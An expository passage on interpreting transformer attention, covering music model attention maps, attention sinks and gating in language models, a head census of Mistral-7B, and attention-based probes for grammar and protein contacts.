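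$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & a_2 & a_1 & a_0\\ 0 & b_2 & b_1 & b_0\\ 0 & c_2 & c_1 & c_0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix} 0 & a_2 & a_1\\ a_0 & 0 & b_2\\ b_1 & b_0 & 0\\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix} a_0 & 0 & b_2\\ b_1 & b_0 & 0\\ c_2 & c_1 & c_0\end{pmatrix}$$

Every number on or below the diagonal is now in the right place. The three above it belong to later positions, and the causal mask removes them. Skewing removes only the larger of two memory requirements, because the table of scores still grows with the square of the length and takes about 16 MB per head for 2,048 tokens. It raised the longest sequence that fitted on a 16 GB graphics processor from 650 tokens to 3,500.

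### Two maps of generated music

The appendix to *Music Transformer* has two attention maps, drawn as lines over a piano roll of music the model generated. In one, the melody repeatedly rises and falls in a triangular shape. The query is a note at one of the later peaks, and it attends to the high notes at all the earlier peaks, back to the beginning of the piece. In the other, the query is a left-hand note that attends to the notes just before it and especially to earlier left-hand chords. Huang and colleagues cautiously presented the maps as a glimpse of how the model might build recurring structure.

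The lines in the first map have more than one possible explanation. They look as if the model recognises its own motif, but the peaks are all high notes, so a head that attends to any high pitch could produce much the same lines. If the motif recurs regularly, the peaks are also evenly spaced, and several heads that attend at fixed distances could produce similar lines too. Separating these explanations would require a passage with high notes outside the motif. Similarly, the left-hand map could come from a head that attends mostly to notes of similar pitch.

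A chosen example can establish that a pattern occurs. At least one query in this model gave visible weight to notes as far back as the opening, so the model can attend that far back. We don't know how common the pattern is, because a minute of music has about 2,000 queries and each picture shows one. We also can't tell from the picture whether the later peak depended on the earlier ones.

With their interactive piano roll, Dinculescu and Vaswani found that on Bach chorales, a model with relative attention attended more consistently than one without it to all four voices at the previous time step and to the chords before it. At cadences, the chord progressions that close a phrase, it attended to the beginning of the phrase, which they thought let it shape the phrase as an arc. The "duo" mode on Magenta's page compares the two models on one existing chorale. Using the same piece for both is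 a sensible control, since two generated pieces would also differ in their notes. But this is only one piece, and the claim about the arc needs a test in which the model can't attend to the start of the phrase.

### Losses, continuations and a listening test

Huang and colleagues had better evidence that relative attention improved the model overall. The validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in pieces it wasn't trained on, fell from 1.861 to 1.835 on piano performances and from 0.417 to 0.357 on chorales. If the losses are in nats, the usual unit, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 3% for piano and 6% for chorales.

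Much of the gain on chorales may have come from keeping track of the grid. Samples from the relative transformer kept the strict rotation of four voices, which the regular transformer's samples lost. When Huang and colleagues gave the regular model clearer position signals and labels for the voices, its loss fell to 0.370 without relative attention. The relative model reached 0.347 with the same additions, so the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.023. On piano, a version of relative attention in which each layer could attend only to the current and previous blocks of 512 tokens had a loss of 1.840, almost as low as the version without that limit. Information can travel further over several layers, but the losses provide little evidence that direct attention to the distant past made much difference.

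Continuations of a given opening are better evidence about structure. Three models each continued a motif from Chopin's Étude Op. 10, No. 5, producing continuations twice as long as the training sequences. The relative model developed the motif into phrases that it repeated and varied. The regular transformer reused the motif more uniformly and deteriorated beyond the training length, while the LSTM soon drifted to other material. These examples, too, were selected, but readers can listen to them and judge for themselves.

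In the listening test, people heard two continuations of the same opening and rated which was more musical. Each of the six match-ups had ten pairs of excerpts, and three people rated each pair, for a total of 180 comparisons.

| Match-up | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative vs regular transformer | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| Relative transformer vs LSTM | 18 | 1 | 11 |
| Relative transformer vs real music | 11 | 4 | 15 |
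| Regular transformer vs LSTM | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Regular transformer vs real music | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| LSTM vs real music | 6 | 2 | 22 |

The preference for relative over regular attention was statistically significant, although the 30 ratings cover only ten pairs of excerpts. The LSTM had a higher loss on held-out performances than the regular transformer (1.969 against 1.861) but did better against it with listeners than that gap would suggest, so predicting well is evidently different from sounding musical.

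The test provides little evidence about long-term structure, because each continuation lasted only 10 to 15 seconds. Huang and colleagues kept the excerpts to the training length, half the length of the Chopin continuations, so that the regular transformer's output would not deteriorate. In 15 seconds, a motif can return several times, but a whole section rarely can. The short excerpts may also explain why the test showed no significant difference between the relative transformer and real music, although Huang and colleagues had no doubt that the real music was better.

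### Averages over many pieces

Later researchers studied what attention in music models captures more generally. In *What Musical Knowledge Does Self-Attention Learn?*, Keller, Loiseau and Bigo (2021) trained a Music Transformer on MAESTRO, a collection of 1,276 piano performances. They averaged the maps of the four heads in its last layer and used the result as input to a linear classifier that predicted which of two composers had written a passage. The classifier did better than chance, especially with longer passages and with composers born many years apart, such as Bach and Chopin.

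Cadences were harder to detect. On 64-token passages from 24 Bach fugues, the classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.458, against 0.315 for random guessing. The maps therefore contain some information about cadences, but the model might not use it, because a classifier can exploit regularities in the maps that don't affect the notes the model predicts.

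Keller and colleagues also found that attention rarely reached more than five tokens in either direction. Their method would have hidden longer links, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the map that reached back to the opening of a piece. They averaged the weights between each pair of positions over 1,000 passages per composer. A motif returns at a different place in each passage, so averaging weakens the links between its occurrences but preserves links at a fixed distance. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which is about two seconds of music at 2,000 tokens per minute.

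Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multitrack Music Transformer*, objected that earlier analyses of attention in music covered only a few selected samples. They measured whether notes a given number of beats apart receive more weight than their numbers would predict:

$$\text{gain}(k)=\frac{\text{weight between notes }k\text{ beats apart}}{\text{all weight}}-\frac{\text{pairs of notes }k\text{ beats apart}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

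Dong and colleagues calculated the gain in attention for pairs a given number of beats apart, which is their share of the attention weight minus their share of all pairs. If 2% of pairs are four beats apart and receive 5% of the weight, the gain is 0.03. In the last layer of an orchestral music model, tested on 100 pieces, two of the eight heads gave extra weight to nearby beats. Several others gave extra weight to notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats back, which is a whole number of bars in common time. The same calculation for pitch showed extra weight on notes that form a consonant interval with the current one, such as a fourth, a fifth or an octave.

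The measure is biased toward short distances. Notes near the start of a piece have few earlier notes to attend to, all of them close by, so even a head that spread its weight evenly would show a positive gain at short distances. But this bias can't explain peaks at every fourth beat. The result is good evidence that the model's attention follows the metre, and it is more general than anything in the Music Transformer appendix. It doesn't show that the model finds repeated motifs, because a head that attends to the same beat of earlier bars would produce the peaks whatever notes were there.

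How far back a model attends also varies between layers. In *Choir Transformer*, Zhou, Zhu and Wang (2023) found that the third and fourth layers of a six-layer model of choral music attended mostly within 200 tokens, while the other four gathered information from the whole piece. A map from one layer therefore doesn't reliably show how far back the whole model attends.

### Changing the weights or the music

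Averages still don't show whether the output depends on the attention. Won, Chun and Serra (2019), in *Visualizing and Understanding Self-attention based Music Tagging*, encountered this problem with a model that assigns tags such as "piano" or "loud" to four-second recordings. Its attention maps always highlighted the parts with the most energy, even when the tag was "quiet" or "no vocal". Won and colleagues then set the attention weight on one moment to 1 and all others to 0, recorded the effect on each tag, and repeated this for every moment. For a recording that joined a sung passage to one without singing, the moments that contributed to "no vocal" differed from those the attention map highlighted. They concluded that the maps show where the model attends but not why it assigns a tag.

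Recent studies of music-generating models tend to intervene in this way, often without using attention maps. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham (2026) studied cadences in Aria, a transformer for piano music, in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*. They stopped major-key Bach chorales just before the final chord of a cadence and lowered one note of the preceding chord by a semitone. The share of Aria's continuations that resolved to the home chord fell from 87.5% to 51.4%.

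To see where in the network this change took effect, Silberschein and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the altered run into the original run, one layer at a time. Copying it at the first six layers had little effect, but copying it at later layers increasingly pushed the model toward the altered resolution. The method shows the depth at which harmony starts to affect the output at this position. Unlike an attention map, it doesn't identify the earlier notes that supplied the information, so the two could complement each other.

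The most direct test of repetition is in *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, where Fathi (2026) edited the music instead of the model. Small transformers predicted folk tunes from up to 336 earlier tokens, one for each sixteenth note. For 71% of the predicted notes, the preceding 16 tokens had already occurred within that range. When Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrences with material from another tune, the average loss on these notes rose from 0.19 to 1.06 bits. Overwriting equally long passages elsewhere left it at 0.19. When Fathi changed only the note that followed each earlier occurrence, the models' probability for the substituted note rose from 0.3% to 62%, so they were clearly copying from the earlier passage.

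The same experiments suggest caution about piano performances, the kind of music in the Music Transformer maps. In MAESTRO, only 0.8% of the notes had an exact repeat within range, partly because performers never play a passage twice with identical timing. Cutting a trained model's history from 42 seconds to 12 raised its loss only from 2.985 to 3.016 bits. Fathi kept just the highest note at each moment and didn't count varied repeats, while the folk tunes had their repeat signs written out in full, so the contrast between piano and folk music comes partly from the encoding. Longer contexts may also matter more than these results suggest. Fathi reports that Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Piece Training for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence*, found that their models of MAESTRO used music more than 1,024 tokens back.

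In the piece with the triangular melody, overwriting the earlier peaks would show whether Music Transformer needed them to write the later one. Huang and colleagues report no such test, and even a positive result might apply only to the model they trained. Fathi trained ten folk-tune models with 96 tokens of context that differed only in their random starting point. Six suddenly became much better during training, mostly by learning to copy, and four did not within the time allowed. With 192 tokens of context, all ten models made the jump. Fathi likens it to the sudden appearance of induction heads in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that these heads are the source of much of those models' ability to learn from context.

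## Measuring attention over large bodies of text

Researchers measure how common a pattern is by counting how often it appears across many inputs. They reduce each map to a few numbers, usually starting with how far back a head attends and how widely it spreads its weight.

### Attention distance and entropy

A head's mean attention distance is the average of i − j, the number of positions between the attending token i and the attended token j, with each pair weighted by its attention weight:

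$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}(x)}$$

The sums cover every text x in the collection and every pair of positions in it. Entropy measures how widely token i spreads its weight:

$$H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

The entropy of a token's attention weights runs from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to ln n, when n tokens have equal weight. In the A B A B example, the fourth token had weights of 0.06, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.44, so its mean attention distance is 0.06 × 3 + 0.44 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.44 × 0 = 1.12. Its entropy is 1.06, and the maximum for four tokens is ln 4 = 1.39.

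Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, calculated mean attention distance and entropy for the 144 heads of the small GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Distances were longest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. They were longer in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4, perhaps because many heads in those first two layers spread their weight over the whole sentence, which raises the average without singling out any distant word. Over all heads, distance and entropy tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.61). The clearest exception was a head in layer 5 that attended to individual words in repeated phrases. It had the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, but an entropy of only 0.41. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long-range dependence, but they show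 that a head can have a long mean distance without spreading its weight widely.

Heads that behave very differently can also have the same average. Suppose one head always attends 50 tokens back, while another attends to the previous token nine times out of ten and 491 tokens back the tenth time. Both have a mean distance of 50 and an entropy of 0. Vig and Belinkov's variability score can help separate such heads. It compares the weight between two positions in each text with the average weight between those positions over all texts. A head that attends purely by position has the same map for every text and scores 0. A head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token scored 0.004.

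### Finding the attention sink

Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token of each sentence from these figures. That token received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. They called this null attention, consistent with Vig's interpretation of the same pattern in single maps.

Including the first token would have made the mean distance mostly reflect the length of the text. If a token at position 1,000 gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to the token 10 back, its mean distance is 0.6 × 999 + 0.4 × 10, or about 603. At position 2,000, the same behaviour gives about 1,203. Without the first token, the mean distance is 10 in both cases. However, excluding the first token can make a nearly inactive head look long-range. If a token gives 0.99 to the first token and 0.01 to a word 500 back, rescaling the remaining weight gives a mean distance of 500. The formula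 above limits this problem because it adds up the weights over all tokens before dividing, so this token counts only a hundredth as much as one that gives the first token no weight.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on endless text, and to save memory they kept the keys and values of only the most recent 1,024 tokens. The perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book then rose to 5,158. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss; a model guessing evenly among five tokens would have a perplexity of 5.) When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Falcon-7B depended less on its first tokens, and its perplexity rose from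 12.12 to 17.90 without them.

The collapse follows from the softmax. If the first token holds 0.9 of a head's weight, the other tokens share 0.1. Deleting the first token removes its term from the denominator, so every other weight becomes ten times as large. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream then adds a lot.

### Why the softmax produces sinks

An attention head's weights have to sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing it responds to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. In their example, this marker had the shortest value vector of any token and the apostrophe had the longest, so the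 head changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve one artificial task. The model has to output the average of the past tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. As the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, its attention weight on a fixed sink token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the paper proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Trained models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solved the task without a sink.

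The causal mask makes the first token a convenient place for spare attention weight. Every later token can attend to it, and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never adds information from other tokens to its vector. But when Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) put the same token at the second or third position of every training sequence in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the attention sink formed there instead.

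Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on natural text of 64 tokens, and 91% did on random tokens. None did when the input was one token repeated 64 times. With that input, all the values are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same, and every position ends up with the same vector as the first. The weight that would have gone to one sink is divided among all the positions. GPT2-XL adds a separate signal for each absolute position, which keeps the positions distinct, and 62% of its heads still had a sink on the repeated token. An input of one repeated token is therefore a poor test of how a head handles repetition.

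### Very large activations at sink tokens

The residual stream at a sink token usually contains a few very large values. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the stream vector is 614 times as long at the beginning-of-sequence token as at the median token, and 712 times as long at the first newline. The vectors at later newlines are of ordinary length.

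In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how these numbers create a sink. In Llama 2 7B, an early feed-forward network adds huge values to a few entries of the first token's vector. They stay in the stream until a network near the end cancels them by adding matching values of the opposite sign. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard size. If a vector is (4000, 1, −2, 1), rescaling it to length 2 gives roughly (2, 0.0005, −0.001, 0.0005). The other entries are now close to zero, so the result is nearly the same whatever the token was. The head's key matrix turns this constant vector into a constant key, and the head can learn queries that score highly against that key in any text. In the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these huge values when placed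 first.

Large activations are only one way of making a sink. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. When they rescaled the output of each layer before adding it to the stream, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink measure fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Shrinking each head's queries and keys from 128 entries to 8 had a much larger effect, lowering the measure to 4.1%. This suggests that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

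### What sinks do for the model

The best-supported account is that a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues gave small models an extra key in each head, with its value fixed at zero so that weight on it contributed nothing. In the trained model, 73% of the heads used the extra key as a sink, none used the first token, and the loss was practically unchanged. An extra value without a key had no such effect. When they fixed the extra value at a large vector instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token, which suggests that spare weight goes where it affects the output least.

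Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks serve a broader purpose, which is to keep token vectors distinct. Each attention layer averages vectors from different tokens, and after many layers the vectors may become too alike to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink slow this mixing. On this account, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and both did. The first token received an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. Small models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks.

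The direct test of mixing provides weaker evidence. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and found that the change spread further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. But removing that token can break a model. In one of their small models, trained with the token always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from the same kind of damage.

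These accounts are compatible, since a head that is switched off mixes nothing. Sun and colleagues add that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby tokens. In a survey of earlier work, *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions a dissenting view that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a causal model, the first token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so it can't summarise the text, but a later sink, such as a newline, could summarise the text before it.

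### Gates and learned sinks

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with another off switch shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba with models of up to 15 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the attending token:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

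Here Y is the head's output, X is the vector at the attending position, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

| Version of the 15-billion-parameter model | Weight on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
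| Gate on the values instead | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row shows that a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, although it still improves perplexity. The ability to turn the output off is therefore what removes the sink. The row for gated values also confirms that a sink can persist after most of the large activations have gone. Sun and colleagues found that gating had the same effect in their own models.

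Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, but these results count against the strong form of that claim. After Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary one. Heads seem to need some way to add nothing to the output, and in a standard transformer they use the sink.

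A simpler change adds a constant to the softmax. In "softmax-off-by-one", which Xiao and colleagues also tested, the denominator has an extra 1:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a token's scores against four positions are all −3. An ordinary softmax gives each position 0.25. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the new formula gives each about 0.04, and the whole row sums to 0.17. The remaining 0.83 goes to an invisible sink with a value of zero. In small models, this sink didn't fully remove the need for the first tokens. Perplexity was 29,214 with only the recent window kept, and adding one initial token lowered it to 19.90. Models trained with a learned sink token at the start of every sequence did better, reaching 18.01 with only that token added to the window.

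These changes affect how to read an attention map. With an invisible sink, a row's total shows how active the head was, and a program that rescales each row to sum to 1 destroys that information. With a gate, the weights still sum to 1, but a bright line to a distant word may have almost no effect on the output, because the gate may have multiplied the head's result by 0.01. An inactive head in a standard model is easy to recognise by its bright first column, but to interpret a gated model's map, readers also need the gate values.

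### A census of every head in Mistral-7B

In November 2026, Oskin measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distributed their attention weight while the model read 100 passages from four novels. Each passage had 2,048 tokens, and the measurements covered 102,400 attending positions. Sinks received 60% of the weight overall, with a high of 84% in layer 2 and lows of 35 to 39% in layers 0 and 13. Oskin then divided the rest among twelve operations, according to where the attended token was.

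| Attended token | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The attending token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| A content word 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching a mid-layer vector instead of the token | 1.7% |
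| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| A number or formatting token | 3.2% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| None of the twelve: a function word or punctuation mark 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |

About half of the non-sink weight stays within 64 tokens. Distant content words receive 18.4% of it, or about 7% of all weight including the sinks. The classic target of an induction head receives only 1.7%. Per token, the preference for nearby text is stronger than it appears in the table. A token 1,500 positions into a passage has one immediately preceding token but about 1,400 that are 65 or more positions back. If its weight followed the averages, the immediately preceding token would receive about 300 times as much as a typical distant one.

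The definition of a sink probably lowers the figures for distant reading. Oskin's sinks include the beginning-of-sequence token, newlines, the first 64 positions and any token that took more than 5% of the weight in its passage. A character's name that many later words attend to could therefore count as a sink. The passages also limit the distance to about 2,000 tokens, and Oskin studied longer ranges separately.

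Sinks rarely turn a head fully off. Oskin counted a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its weight was on sinks. The median head did this at only 3.8% of positions, and three quarters of heads did it at fewer than 23%. Much of the weight on sinks must therefore come from positions where the head also attends to other tokens, and where the sink reduces the head's output without eliminating it. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens hurt the model more than removing the head, which supports the idea that this weight is harmless only when it stays on the sinks.

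Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads in the census as diffuse, and the median head's main operation held only 23% of its non-sink weight. A few striking examples would therefore suggest more specialisation than the census found. Distant content was the largest category for 490 heads, the previous token for 214 and the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208. These results depend on the categories, since merging the local operations into one family makes 191 heads look almost purely local. They may also depend on the model. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports that some heads in a model with 114 million parameters gave 95 to 97% of their weight to the previous token in short children's stories.

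The effect of repetition is clearer after correcting for distance. Oskin divided the weight on each token by the head's average weight at the same distance, which avoids the bias toward nearby notes in the earlier measurements of music. A token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token received 1.7 times the average for its distance. This rose to 3.8 times if the previous token also matched, and to 4.6 times with three or more matching tokens. Attention therefore increases with the length of the repeat, although longer repeats account for little of the total.

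### Which distant reads help to predict the next token

A small share of the weight can still matter a lot, because exact repeats of unusual material are rare in prose. Oskin took the 16 heads with the most weight on each of the largest operations and built simple prediction rules from their attention to find out which reads carry information about the next token. One rule finds where the heads attend and copies whatever followed the current token there. The other predicts the token just after the place they attend to. Oskin added each rule to a fixed predictor based on the words of the text and measured how much more often the combination agreed with Mistral-7B's top prediction. Oskin selected the heads using one half of the novels and tested the rules on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

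| Rule | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attention to the token itself, the previous token or 9 to 16 back | at most 0.08 |
| Attention 17 to 64 tokens back | 0.29 and 0.27 |
| Copying from the latest occurrence of the current token, without attention | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| Copying from the occurrence chosen by the best text-only method | up to 0.96 |
| Copying from the occurrence that 16 distant-reading heads attend to | 1.56 and 1.60 |

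Only the distant-reading heads beat the methods that ignored attention. They are copying heads, and 13 of the 16 were the same in both halves, all in layers 15 to 22. Their advantage comes from selecting the right earlier occurrence. A text-only rule picks the occurrence whose preceding words match best, but in about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule applied, the heads were right and the text-only rule was wrong. In roughly four fifths of those cases, the occurrence the heads selected had no matching word before it. After "said the", for instance, they went back hundreds of tokens to "said my convict to the" and copied "sergeant". Oskin found that such selections typically led to the same scene or person.

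The gains are small in absolute terms, and the test measures only one kind of usefulness, copying. Attention to the previous token scores near zero because it does something other than copying; Oskin believes that local heads gather information for later layers to use. Oskin also did not remove any of the distant-reading heads here, so the result shows that their attention predicts the model's choice but not that it causes that choice.

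### Recurring shapes in maps of code

The census needs categories chosen in advance, whereas AP-MAE, the map-completing model in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, can be used to discover them. By learning to fill in the hidden half of a map, it learns to summarise the map in 512 numbers, and maps with similar summaries form clusters. The study collected maps from three StarCoder2 models on random tokens and on ten kinds of Java completion, such as a variable name, a number or a closing bracket. It clustered the maps of each head separately, about 110,000 per head.

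A cluster could group maps whose diagonals lay in different places, whereas averaging the maps cell by cell would have blurred the diagonals. Besides the familiar diagonals and vertical lines, some heads produced square blocks crossed by diagonals, a shape the study had not found described before. The blocks did not appear on random tokens, so they may depend on the structure of real code.

To test whether the shapes carry information, the study trained a classifier for each kind of completion to predict whether StarCoder2's answer was correct, given only the cluster that each head's map belonged to. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 55 and 60% on variable names and strings, and just over 70% on line endings with the largest model. The maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but not much for most tasks.

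The study then zeroed the output of the heads whose clusters had most influenced the classifier. For line endings, removing a few heads from the 15-billion-parameter model gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in a sample of 2,000, or 13.6%. This was the best result from many combinations of task, model and number of heads. The model had also originally got half the sample wrong, which may leave more room for improvement than ordinary use does.

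In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, accuracy on strings fell to zero after the removal of 100 heads whose maps the classifier associated with wrong answers, or 200 whose maps it associated with right ones. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the classifier had picked out heads that the model needs. However, removing just a few heads from either group improved accuracy, so a head whose map has a shape associated with right answers does not necessarily help to produce them.

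## Comparing maps with structure known from other sources

Measures of distance and shape describe how a head attends, but they don't show whether the tokens it links are related in a way that matters outside the model. Testing this requires a record of related positions made independently of the model, such as linguists' grammatical annotations of many thousands of sentences or laboratory measurements of the shapes of folded proteins. Researchers can then score a head by how well its attention predicts the recorded relations. They need to compare the score with a baseline, because some related positions are easy to guess.

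### Grammatical relations in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested the 144 heads of BERT's base version, without further training, on newspaper sentences annotated to link each word to the word that governs it grammatically. In "the dog chased a cat", for example, "cat" depends on "chased" as its direct object, and "a" depends on "cat". BERT splits some words into several tokens, so Clark and colleagues summed the weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them. They then took the word that received the most weight as the head's prediction and counted how often it matched the annotation.

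Many grammatical relations join neighbouring words, so a head that attends by position could score well without responding to grammar. The baseline therefore picks the word at a fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Verb particle ("gave **up**") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner ("**the** dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
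| Passive auxiliary ("**was** seen") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("**stock** market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but choosing words by position alone achieves most of that accuracy. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is only 0.2 points more accurate than always choosing the next word. The heads for determiners and direct objects are much more convincing, with leads of more than 40 points over choosing by position. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation favours the heads slightly, but it can hardly explain leads that large. No single head does well across grammatical relations as a whole.

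These relations mostly span short distances. Coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, usually spans more text, and the obvious baseline for it is matching repeated words. In texts cut to 128 tokens, Clark and colleagues found a head that picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple set of rules was right 69% of the time. The head beat word matching by 6 points for proper names, which writers tend to repeat exactly, and by 18 points for common nouns, perhaps because the head can match synonyms.

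### What a fitted probe can supply

Knowledge of grammar may be spread over several heads. To measure it, Clark and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts known structure from the internal numbers of a larger one. Their simplest probe gives each head two adjustable numbers and scores word i as the governor of word j by

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)$$

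where α is the attention weight of head k between the two words, in either direction. A second version makes w and u depend on the two words, using ready-made word vectors called GloVe. It can learn, for instance, to rely on the determiner head when the dependent word is "the".

A probe trained on annotated examples may learn from them that determiners attach to nouns, or that governors tend to be close by, which would raise its accuracy even if the maps contained no grammar. Clark and colleagues ran two controls for this, measuring the share of words whose governor each probe correctly identified.

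| Input to the probe | Governors found |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the next word) | 26% |
| Word vectors and distance, no attention | 58% |
| Word vectors and attention from a BERT with mostly random weights | 30% |
| Attention alone | 61% |
| Word vectors and attention | 77% |

The control that omits attention reaches 58% from words and distance alone, so the more careful reading of the 77% is that attention adds 19 points to what a small network can work out without it. The control with random weights tests whether fitting the probe is enough to extract grammar from arbitrary maps. That probe reached only 30%, because it uses word vectors only to multiply the attention weights, and they can't help much when the maps are uninformative.

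### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called residues once they are part of the chain. The chain folds, so residues far apart in the sequence can end up touching. Biologists usually count two residues as in contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. A change to one often requires a compensating change to the other to preserve the fold, and over evolution this leaves statistical links between the two positions. A protein language model, trained to fill in hidden residues, could use those links without being trained on structures.

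Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared attention in five such models with measured structures. For each head, they calculated what share of the pairs with a weight above 0.3 were contacts at least six positions apart. The best head in each model reached between 44.5% and 63.2%, while 1.3% of all residue pairs were contacts. They also compared the results with those from randomly shuffled attention weights. The background rate of 1.3% is an easier baseline to beat than Clark's fixed offset, because it doesn't account for the distance between residues. Some heads also attended disproportionately to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules. In one model, 22 heads directed over half of their strong attention to these sites, which made up 4.8% of positions.

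*Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-step procedure for combining attention heads into a contact predictor. The paper's main model, ESM-1b, has 660 heads.

1. Run the protein through the model once and record all 660 maps.
2. Make each map symmetric by adding it to its mirror image, because if residue 10 touches residue 50, residue 50 also touches residue 10.
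3. Subtract the weight that two positions would share merely because both receive a lot of attention. This is the average product correction:

$$\hat F_{ij}=F_{ij}-\frac{F_{i\cdot}\,F_{\cdot j}}{F_{\cdot\cdot}}$$

4. Feed the 660 corrected numbers for each pair of residues into a logistic regression, which outputs a probability of contact:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\left(\beta_0+\sum_{h=1}^{660}\beta_h\,\hat F^{(h)}_{ij}\right)$$

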